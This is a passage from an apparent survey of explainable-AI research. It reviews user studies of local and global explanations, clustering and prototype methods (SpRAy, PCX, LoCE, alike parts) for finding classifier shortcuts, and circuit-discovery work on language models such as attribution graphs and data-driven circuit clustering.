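*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021), an older experiment, included the local-only condition that Schrouff and colleagues lacked. It compared local explanations, global explanations and both together. People with both were more confident that they could explain how they wanted the system to change than people with either one alone. Of 30 participants, nine said they forgot or rarely used the local explanations, while one said the same of the global explanation. This preference may partly reflect the design, since people could use the global explanation to adjust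 the system. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites the experiment as evidence that both kinds together are better than either alone. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the comparisons measured confidence and their p-values were not corrected for multiple testing.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports mixed evidence from other applications. Global explanations improved understanding and reduced excessive trust in some studies, but only added to people's workload in others. They tended to help when people had to judge a prediction, such as a person's risk of reoffending, from data whose connection to the outcome was unclear. They helped less when people could check the prediction themselves, for example by reading the text the model had classified.

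A person affected by a decision may have little use for a global explanation. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations of credit decisions against European data-protection law. The global charts did not help them understand the decision, and they asked for the factors that applied to the individual customer. One suspected that the chart was misleading about whether moving money from savings to a current account would improve the chance of getting credit.

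Several recent studies measure only people's opinions of explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), language models wrote explanations to accompany charts about a model's behaviour. Perceived understanding rose by an estimated 0.36 for local charts and 0.32 for global ones, not a significant difference, and the gains in trust were almost identical. *LLEXICORP* (2025) combines descriptions of the concepts behind one prediction into a written summary, which 75% of participants found helpful. These ratings are relevant to whether people will use an explanation, but they can't replace a test of accuracy, since the Integrated Gradients group was confident in answers that were nearly random.

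Other experiments cannot separate the effects of global and local explanations because every participant received both. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), 20 people used two global methods and one local method, either one after another or all together. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) presented local and global images side by side, and participants relied on each about equally. They trusted the objectively more certain model more, but the result doesn't show which kind of image was responsible.

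*INSIGHTS* (2026) provides the closest evidence about summaries. It compared a new way of choosing examples to summarise a model that makes predictions from time series with an existing method, ProtoDash. Among 103 participants, those who saw the new summary identified the model's behaviour correctly 77% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw the ProtoDash summary. Chance was 33%, so both summaries were useful, but the difference between them was not quite significant (p = 0.08). People also found the task less demanding with the new summary. The experiment had no group that studied individual predictions, so it can't show how much understanding people lost, or how much effort they saved, by reading a summary instead.

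Experiments like these are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these substitutes can predict a model's answers without using the explanation. A high score from a language model would then be poor evidence that the explanation would help a person.

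## Image-dataset studies that cluster explanations

One way to summarise a model is to explain every prediction in a dataset, group similar explanations, and read a few from each group. Grouping can separate two predictions made for different reasons only if their explanations differ, so the groups depend on what the explanations contain.

### Grouping heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is an early method of this kind. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* after comparing two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a set of 9,963 photographs containing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that computes statistics about small image patches and applies a linear classifier to those statistics. They recognised horses about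 equally well, with an average precision of 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier.

LRP heatmaps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider to recognise horses, while the Fisher vector classifier often relied on the bottom left corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs have a line of copyright information there, called a source tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse.

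Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is slow and can miss a shortcut that only some images contain. Someone who checked ten random horse photographs, for example, would have about an 11% chance of seeing none with a tag. SpRAy reduces this work in four steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the analysis.
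3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering.
4. Inspect examples from the clusters that are clearly separate from the rest.

Spectral clustering starts from the similarity between every pair of heatmaps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula for it:

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they become more different, at a rate that depends on σ. The method puts these values in a matrix S and computes the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix containing the row totals of S. If the heatmaps form k groups with no similarity between them, k of the eigenvalues are 0.

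Suppose we have two pairs of identical heatmaps, and heatmaps from different pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, suggests two clusters. The eigenvectors for the small eigenvalues give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can use to assign the heatmaps to clusters.

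Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained four clusters of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs. One cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs.

The horse result only shows that SpRAy can recover a known flaw, because the researchers already knew about the tag. The aeroplane photographs are better evidence that it can find new ones. The eigenvalues for the neural network's aeroplane heatmaps had large gaps, and one group of heatmaps highlighted the edges of the image. The network only accepts square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing it strongly affected the network's output,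 confirming that the network had been using the padding. The researchers had missed this flaw when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand.

A later version of SpRAy makes it easier to search datasets with many classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the eigengaps to rank classes, so people can start with those whose heatmaps form the clearest clusters. It also draws a two-dimensional map of the predictions using the coordinates from spectral clustering rather than the original heatmaps, so the groups visible on the map closely match the clusters the algorithm found.

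### Why a cluster of heatmaps has no name

SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it groups predictions by where the relevance is rather than by what the network recognised there. This probably explains why the source tag produced two clusters, since resizing portrait-format and landscape-format photographs to the same shape puts the tag in different places. Clustering heatmaps could also group predictions that rely on different concepts. It would probably put Achtibat and colleagues' three portraits together, because all three heatmaps highlighted the eyes.

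Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies without any human interaction. The grouping is automatic, but a person still has to look at the images and decide what the highlighted areas have in common. This can be difficult when, for example, relevance along a blue border could come from the sky or from the padding. The researchers had to change the padding to find out how much it mattered.

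Concepts that occupy the same pixels are especially hard to distinguish. Delzer and Bender give the example of a network that recognises handwritten zeros, half of them red and half white. The colour and the shape are in the same place, but SpRAy still separated the predictions into two clear clusters, one based on colour and the other on shape. When concepts overlap, they generally recommend clustering the relevance of units in a deeper layer, because those units are more likely to represent the concepts separately. However, people can't read relevance from a deep layer as a heatmap, so they have to infer what a cluster means from its images. This is easy for red digits but harder for something like the texture of a medical scan.

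### Comparing a prediction with a prototype

Dreyer and colleagues avoid some of these problems by replacing the heatmap with a list of concepts. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), turns each prediction into a vector with one number for each channel in a chosen layer. The number is the channel's relevance to the predicted class, added up over all positions in the image. Each number is then divided by the sum of all the numbers' absolute values, so that it is a share of the total. Because the vector contains no positions, a source tag has much the same effect on it wherever the tag appears.

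The next step is to find groups among the vectors of a class's training images. PCX assumes that they come from a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

p(ν) = λ₁ N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂ N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Here ν is the vector for one prediction. Each Gaussian describes one typical way of recognising the class. Its centre μ is the prototype, its weight λ is roughly the share of images that belong to it, and its covariance matrix Σ shows how much the concepts' relevances vary and which tend to rise or fall together. The centre is an average and may not match any real image, so Dreyer and colleagues show the training images closest to it. They illustrate its concepts with CRP heatmaps and reference samples chosen by relevance.

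For a new prediction, PCX calculates the probability density of its vector under each Gaussian and assigns it to the prototype with the highest value. The difference ν − μ then shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a flamingo, and there are two flamingo prototypes:

| | Feather | Red | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
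| Prototype 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Difference from prototype 1 | 0 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Prototype 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Difference from prototype 2 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Other concepts account for the remaining 0.25 of the prediction and of each prototype. The network relied on red 0.30 less and on water 0.30 more than in prototype 1. The prediction is typical of prototype 2, which might represent pale flamingos standing in a lake. If each concept varies independently around both prototypes with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability density is about 6,300 times higher under prototype 2, so PCX assigns the prediction to that prototype.

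The covariance matrix can make one combination of differences more unusual than another, even when the differences are the same size. Suppose that, around some prototype, red and water each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of −0.8, so one usually falls when the other rises. A prediction with 0.1 less red and 0.1 more water than the prototype fits this pattern, and its squared covariance-adjusted distance is 1.1. A prediction with 0.1 more of both breaks the pattern, and its squared distance is 10. Someone who saw only the sizes of the differences would think the two predictions equally unusual.

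"Underused" can also be misleading because the vector contains shares. Suppose feather, red, water and everything else contribute 3, 3.5, 1 and 2.5 points to the flamingo score. Their shares match prototype 1. If only water's contribution changed, rising to 11, feather's share would fall from 0.30 to 0.15 and red's from 0.35 to about 0.18. Both concepts would look underused, although they contributed as many points as before.

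The channels that PCX relies on can also be ambiguous. One channel that mattered for the class "carton" had reference samples showing spider webs and other thin lines. Dreyer and colleagues think the writing on cartons, or a watermark, probably activates it. Two predictions could therefore have identical vectors even if the network responded to printed text in one and a watermark in the other.

### Relevance or activation

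The vectors could contain activations instead of relevances, which would be simpler to compute because activations don't require an attribution method. Dreyer and colleagues compared the two using groups whose correct membership they knew. They chose eight ImageNet classes from one animal family, such as terriers or snakes, computed eight prototypes, and measured how often new predictions matched the correct prototype, which they call coverage. They also tested whether the fitted distributions could identify images from five other classes in the same family as outliers.

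The results below are averages over the layers of VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order. The outlier score is the probability that an outlier ranks as more unusual than an image from the familiar classes.

| Contents of the vectors | Coverage | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, LRP ε-rule | 56.4%, 66.5%, 71.3% | 70.9%, 78.8%, 82.8% |
| Relevance, composite LRP | 42.3%, 56.5%, 50.2% | 65.6%, 73.3%, 68.2% |
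| Average activation | 24.8%, 41.6%, 36.1% | 55.8%, 60.8%, 60.2% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 50% |

Relevance worked much better than activation on both measures. The choice of LRP attribution rule also mattered, changing EfficientNet's coverage by 21 percentage points. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominators to stop the results from exploding, while the composite version ignores negative contributions in the convolutional layers.

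This test may exaggerate the advantage of relevance. Relevance depends on the class the method is explaining, so the vectors for two terrier breeds can differ simply because the network has different weights for the two classes. That difference helps to separate classes, but it wouldn't help to separate two kinds of flamingo prediction, because both start from the same class score.

Relevance had a smaller advantage on faithfulness. Dreyer and colleagues removed concepts in the order given by the nearest class prototype and measured how far the class score fell. Relevance computed with the ε-rule scored 12.2, 14.2 and 7.4 on the three networks, compared with 11.1, 13.1 and 5.9 for average activation. Prototypes made from activations were more stable across different parts of the data in two of the three networks. However, they also spread their values more evenly over the concepts, and prototypes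 that look much alike tend to be stable.

### How many prototypes a class needs

A single prototype for the class "fireboat" in VGG-16 looks like a boat spraying a little water. Four prototypes show boats with fountains of different strengths and boats with none. The single prototype has the same weakness as the average contributions in the ibis example, which described neither of the two images.

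In the flamingo example, a single Gaussian fitted to equal numbers of images from both groups would have its centre at (0.275, 0.225, 0.25). Compared with that centre, the prediction would appear to underuse red by 0.175 and overuse water by 0.15, although it is quite normal for a flamingo in a lake.

Adding prototypes improved coverage and outlier detection in Dreyer and colleagues' experiments. Each prototype also relied on fewer concepts, which makes it easier to read. But the prototypes became less stable, meaning they were more likely to change with a different sample of the training data. Faithfulness didn't improve significantly when the researchers removed all the concepts in order, but it did when they removed only the most relevant 10%. This suggests that additional prototypes mainly help to identify the most important concepts in an image.

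PCX has no rule for choosing the number of prototypes, which Dreyer and colleagues leave to future work. SpRAy's eigengap can suggest a number of clusters, but it depends on σ and on how the user measures similarity, and a dataset may not have a clear gap. The right number also depends on the purpose. A person checking whether a network recognises fireboats at all may need only one prototype, while someone looking for a shortcut may need enough to separate boats with fountains from boats without them.

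The amount of data is another limit. A full covariance matrix for 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries. CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs that Dreyer and colleagues also used, has only about 30 training images per species. That is far too few to determine so many entries without further assumptions, and the researchers acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when data are scarce. K-means, a simpler algorithm, groups vectors by distance and needs no covariances. With Euclidean distances it had slightly lower coverage than PCX's Gaussian mixtures (55.7%, 62.8% and 66.9%), so the covariances helped a little on ImageNet.

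### Flaws that look typical

Dreyer and colleagues found several problems in ImageNet by examining prototypes. The class "tiger cat" had prototypes showing tigers, and "lacewing", an insect, had one showing butterflies with a similar name. Both came from mislabelled photographs. For "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, one prototype showed uniformed men whose heads were outside the picture. Cropping the training images had apparently removed the helmets, so the network had learned to recognise the uniforms.

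These groups were large enough to have their own prototypes, so a search for outliers might have missed them. For example, the concept that mattered most for the prototype of the class "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark covering the whole image. Predictions that relied on the watermark were normal for the class, so a test for unusual predictions would have accepted them. Reading the prototype revealed the problem only because a person recognised that a watermark is not a reasonable way to identify a carton.

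The researchers also found a cluster of cats sitting in cartons among the "carton" images that differed most from the prototype. The network used the cats as evidence for "carton" and made these predictions with high confidence. When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, the cats formed a separate prototype. Whether the same predictions count as outliers or as typical therefore depends on how many prototypes the user chooses. With more prototypes, a new photograph of a cat in a carton would no longer trigger a warning unless someone had already marked the cat prototype as a flaw.

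Conversely, an unusual prediction can be correct. Dreyer and colleagues show four correct predictions with low likelihoods: an ostrich behind a fence, a sleeping tiger cat on a blanket with a jaguar pattern, a stuffed eagle hanging in a room, and a blurry ambulance. In PCX's explanation of the ostrich prediction, the fence was highly relevant and concepts for the head's shape were missing. This is useful because the network might label another fenced animal an ostrich. But the difference from the prototype doesn't show whether the network would have recognised the ostrich without the fence. Testing that would require removing the fence.

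### Images from outside the training data

If PCX can measure how unusual a prediction is, it should also detect images unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a room given to a bird classifier. Dreyer and colleagues compared PCX with several established detectors. One treats a low value of the network's highest class probability as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Another, called Energy, combines all the class scores into one number. The table gives the probability that each method ranks an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one, averaged over three networks and four outside datasets.

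| Training data | PCX | Energy | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 98.0% | 87.4% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten types of object) | 87.2% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet (first 50 classes) | 99.1% | 99.6% | 95.9% |

PCX was best on birds, but Energy was slightly better on the other two datasets. Energy's average for birds was low mainly because it did badly on EfficientNet, though PCX also beat it on the other two networks. These tests used only one prototype per class, so the results support modelling relevances but don't show whether dividing a class into several prototypes helps.

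PCX lets a reader investigate its mistakes. In one case, VGG-16 classified a blurry image from an outside dataset as a Windsor tie, and PCX rated the prediction as normal because a "blur" concept was highly relevant to both the image and the prototype. Many of the training images for that class were low-resolution, so the network had learned to associate blur with ties. PCX explained the error clearly once the researchers had noticed it, but its likelihood score had not flagged it, because a shortcut shared by many training images counts as normal under PCX.

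### Grouping the ways a network represents a concept

SpRAy and PCX group explanations of predictions. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) applies a similar idea to concepts. TCAV and similar methods represent a concept such as "car" by a single direction in a layer. But a network may represent nearby and distant cars differently, and a single direction then averages over them. According to the paper, even 50 to 100 training images are enough for the less common forms of a concept to be lost in the average.

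The local concept embedding (LoCE) method computes a separate vector for each image of a concept, such as a car. A person first marks which pixels show the car. The method then finds a weight for each channel so that the weighted sum of the channels' activation maps matches the marked area as closely as possible. Suppose nearby cars activate channel A and distant cars activate channel B. The vectors will be close to (1, 0) for nearby cars and (0, 1) for distant cars. If nine-tenths of the cars are nearby, the average vector is about (0.9, 0.1), which hardly reveals the second group.

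Fitting a Gaussian mixture to the vectors can recover such groups and show that concepts overlap. In an early layer of DETR, a network that locates objects in photographs, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks partly overlapped, which suggests that the layer doesn't separate these vehicles clearly. Mikriukov and colleagues found such subgroups and overlaps across three datasets and six types of network, including vision transformers.

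LoCEs start from a concept that a person has named, so their clusters are easier to interpret than SpRAy's. But someone has to mark the concept in every image, and the method can't find a watermark that nobody thought to mark. An image with both a nearby and a distant car also gets only one vector, which mixes the two. The vectors can reflect the background too, because the method learns to distinguish the car from its surroundings. Mikriukov and colleagues see this as a way to discover that a network's representation of a car depends on the road.

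They criticise SpRAy for grouping only the importance of input features, which doesn't reveal the knowledge stored inside a network. LoCEs have the opposite limitation. A vector that separates distant cars from the background shows that the layer contains information about distant cars, but not that the network used it for its output. LoCEs are therefore closer to activation than to relevance, and a cluster of them doesn't explain a group of predictions.

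### Prototypes for data in tables

Prototypes can also summarise models that work with tables of numbers, such as patients' ages and glucose levels. Here, a prototype is usually a real training example rather than an average. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) studied prototypes for random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. Two examples count as similar if they end up in the same branches of many trees. A standard algorithm chooses the prototypes to minimise the total distance from every training example to its nearest prototype.

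A reader who sees a patient next to a similar patient still has to work out which similarities matter. Karolczak and Stefanowski compute the importance of each feature for both patients, multiply the two values, and highlight the features whose product is above average, which they call "alike parts". For the flamingo example and prototype 1, the products would be 0.09 for feather, 0.0175 for red and 0.04 for water. The average is about 0.049, so only feather would be highlighted. PCX's difference vector complements this by showing the missing red and the additional water, but it assigns feather a value of 0.

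Small differences can determine which concepts are highlighted. For prototype 2, the products are 0.075 for feather, 0.16 for water and 0.005 for the third concept, and the threshold is their average, 0.08. Water would be highlighted and feather would narrowly miss, although feather is important to both the prediction and the prototype.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also include feature importance in the choice of prototypes:

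total cost = sum over examples of (distance to the nearest prototype + β × overlap in feature importance)

The overlap is large when the same features are important for the example and its prototype, and β determines how heavily the formula penalizes it. The aim is to choose prototypes that depend on a wider variety of features. For a diabetes dataset, the original method highlighted only glucose when comparing a patient with the nearest prototype, while the new method also highlighted age and family history. But penalizing overlap can favour prototypes that share fewer important features with the examples they represent, which seems to work against the goal of showing readers what an example and its prototype have in common.

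To check whether the prototypes represent the model well, the researchers gave each test example the label of its nearest prototype and measured how often this matched the random forest's prediction. They used six datasets and three selection algorithms, giving 18 comparisons. With the better of two ways to measure feature importance, the new objective improved the match rate in ten comparisons, left it unchanged in four and reduced it in four. On the wine quality data, one algorithm's match rate rose from 79.8% to 86.7%, while on the airline passenger satisfaction data another's fell from 94.2% to 85.6%. The overall improvement was not quite significant (p ≈ 0.068), and using the better of the two importance measures favours the new method.

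Of the three selection algorithms, one uses a fixed number of prototypes for each class, another uses a fixed total, and A-PETE keeps adding prototypes until the relative improvement becomes too small. The user still has to decide what counts as too small. Without the new objective, the algorithm with a fixed number per class matched the random forest better than A-PETE on four datasets, equally well on one and worse on one.

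A high match also doesn't mean the prototypes give the right reasons, since the model can give two patients the same diagnosis for different reasons. Karolczak and Stefanowski have not yet tested whether alike parts help people understand a prediction, which they call crucial future work.

### Groups too small to form a cluster

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under conditions in which rare cases matter most. In one dataset, a network had to distinguish smiling from unsmiling faces, and every photograph had a watermark. The watermark was bold in 98% of the smiling photographs and faint in 98% of the others, so the network learned to rely on it and was likely to fail on photographs that broke this pattern. A training set of 800 images contained only eight smiling faces with a faint watermark and eight unsmiling faces with a bold one.

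Such groups are hard to find by clustering. A Gaussian mixture with a limited number of prototypes can often fit the data better by splitting a group of 392 images in two than by using one prototype for a group of eight. Spectral clustering can separate a small group, but only if its heatmaps are clearly more similar to one another than to the rest. In this example the watermark is in the same corner of every photograph, so the heatmaps may differ mainly in how strongly that corner counts for or against a smile.

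Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five datasets, including medical images, and concluded that it performs poorly with complex features and with very uneven groups. They wanted to use its clusters as labels for methods that correct a network's reliance on shortcuts, many of which require each image's group. If the clustering puts the eight exceptions in the wrong group, the correction method will be trained on the wrong examples.

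An alternative is to search for outliers, because eight unusual images can each receive a low likelihood without resembling one another. But the search may also return images that are unusual for harmless reasons, like the ostrich behind the fence. Random inspection is also unreliable, since someone who looked at 50 of the 400 smiling photographs would miss all eight exceptions about a third of the time. The validation set had only two images from each rare group, so a single error changed the network's measured accuracy on that group by 50 percentage points.

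## Language-model studies that compare explanations across prompts

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Most current models are transformers. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. These components add their outputs to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, which later components take as input.

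Researchers often explain a model's behaviour with a circuit, the subset of components and connections they hold responsible for it. A circuit for a whole task, such as adding two numbers, is a global view, while a circuit for one prompt is a sample-level explanation. Researchers usually find a task's circuit by scoring every connection on each example, averaging the scores, and keeping the connections with the highest averages. If the model handles the task's prompts in different ways, the resulting circuit may describe none of them well, just as the average contributions described neither of the two ibis images.

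### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) explain single prompts with attribution graphs. Because MLP neurons are often polysemantic, they trained a substitute for the MLP blocks called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it imitates what the MLP blocks compute instead of rebuilding a layer's activations. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

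In an 18-layer model, the substitute built with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to explain. They add error terms to correct the differences between the transcoder's outputs and the real ones, and they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. The local replacement model's outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt.

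Freezing these values also makes the direct effects between features linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w is the weight of all the direct paths from s to t. This is the same calculation as for the floppy-ear unit's relevance, with a later feature in place of the Labrador score. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so nothing is left over for an attribution method to divide arbitrarily.

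In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path ran through features that promote the first letter of its word, then to features that promote "DAG".

Each part of such a graph depends on the prompt, which sets the activation a_s, the error terms, and the frozen attention patterns that w depends on. The researchers also prune the graph to the nodes that most influenced that prompt's output. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can be badly wrong further away.

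Even the features may not recur on similar prompts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable Anthropic model, completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. To deal with this, they manually group related features into supernodes, such as "say during", but they acknowledge that this is slow, probably loses information, and makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises.

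A transcoder also has global weights between features, which don't depend on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to understand, partly because many connections link unrelated features and play no useful role. The weights made more sense when the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promoted answers ending in 5. This global view became readable only after the researchers used individual prompts to decide which features to leave out.

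Attribution graphs also leave out a lot. Because attention is frozen, they show what information moved between positions but not why. When a model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though an answer can depend on a feature being suppressed. The researchers checked the edges by switching off features in the original model and measuring the effect on other features. These effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions, so the graphs are informative, but any particular edge still needs testing.

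### One circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what the usual averaging does when a dataset contains more than one mechanism. They measured a circuit's faithfulness with the formula

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer to an altered prompt. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it disabled, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with the whole model disabled. Disabling a part means replacing its values with those from the altered prompt. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same m as the full model, and 0 means that it has the same m as the empty circuit. Scores can also fall below 0 or exceed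 1.

The tasks included addition and entity binding, in which the model completes a text such as "The coin is in box A, the pen is in box B. Box B contains the". The researchers looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of connections each time.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
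| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, which suggests that the model uses a different mechanism for each. But the circuit from the mixed prompts does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for it. Someone who knew only the mixed circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

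However, the procedure had mostly merged two specialised circuits, one for addition and one for entity binding, into a single mixed circuit. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The researchers found the same pattern with other pairs of tasks, two other models and two other ways of scoring connections.

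High faithfulness therefore shows that a circuit contains enough of the model to produce the right answers, but not that the model uses the same parts of that circuit for every prompt. The mixed circuit was more faithful than the specialised one on entity binding, so a small difference in faithfulness is a poor reason to prefer one circuit to another.

### Variants of the same task

A single task may contain several mechanisms, which is a more realistic risk than someone deliberately looking for one circuit for both addition and entity binding. To test this, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. The tasks were addition, entity binding, sequence completion and indirect object identification (IOI). In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated sequence. In IOI, it has to complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom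 went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann".

Researchers found a circuit for each variant of a task and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the estimated noise.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
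| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. One of the largest drops in faithfulness came from changing which item the question was about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more connections than those for distant ones, and transferred better.

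The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. The mechanism for a more difficult variant may include everything the easier variant requires, as a circuit for adding three numbers might also add two. Or the two mechanisms may differ but overlap.

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, including all nine sequence-completion pairs. How well one circuit can represent a whole task evidently depends on the task, and a reader can't predict it from the task's name.

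### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues propose to divide the prompts into groups first and then find a circuit for each group in the usual way. They call this Data-driven Circuit Discovery. Their version of the grouping step clusters explanations of individual predictions, as SpRAy and PCX do for images:

1. Score every connection in the model on each prompt. This gives a list of about 10,000 numbers per prompt for GPT-2 Small and about a million for Llama.
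2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only whether each connection is in the set.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most.
4. Group the compressed lists with k-means.

The method isn't given each prompt's task or variant. Even so, when the researchers mixed prompts from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the method divided IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven clusters, four for IOI and three for sequence completion. The circuits for the sequence-completion clusters had high faithfulness on that task and almost none on IOI, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse. When the researchers divided the same prompts at random, each circuit worked on both tasks, so the specialization came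 from the clustering, not just from having several circuits.

The method also did fairly well on the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for a random division. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker separation. Random groups produced such a separation in two of the seven.

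For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. The method therefore separates prompts whose mechanisms are very different, but it is unreliable when the mechanisms partly overlap, as they did in most of the pairs.

This is one reason Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms. The clusters also depend on scores that may not reflect what the model does, and on choices such as the number of clusters. For the variants, the researchers set this number to match how many variants they had put in, because their automatic rule divided the prompts too finely. Someone studying an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know how many variants to expect. A person still has to work out what each cluster represents, and how to assign a new prompt to a cluster is an open question.

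### Tracing what attention responds to

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from circuits for single prompts. Their method, ACC++, explains the attention patterns that attribution graphs freeze. A head's score for attending from position d to position s is

score = Σ σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions. The paired directions u_k and v_k and their strengths σ_k come from the head's weights. The score rises when earlier components have written matching information at the two positions, along u_k at one and v_k at the other. What one component writes along one such direction is a signal.

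An attention head converts its scores for all positions into weights that add up to 1, so a signal affects the weights only if it changes some scores more than others. Suppose two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, which gives the first token 88% of the attention. If a signal adds 2 to the first score, removing it leaves scores of 1 and 1, and the first token's share falls to 50%. If a signal adds 1 to both scores, removing it leaves 2 and 0, and the first token still gets 88%.

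ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards. At each attention head it reaches, it ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit. This takes one model run per prompt. For IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, the average circuit had 85 nodes and 154 edges. ACC++ is weakest at explaining MLP blocks, which attribution graphs cover in the most detail, because its circuits don't show what caused an MLP block to write a signal.

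### Families of circuits

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts with two orders of names and 15 wordings, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They measured how many signals each pair of circuits shared and clustered the circuits by this overlap.

GPT-2 Small's circuits formed two clusters, one for prompts that mention the recipient first and one for those that mention the recipient second. Wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, had more small clusters, and these followed the wording. A list of prompt types that is right for one model may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same task.

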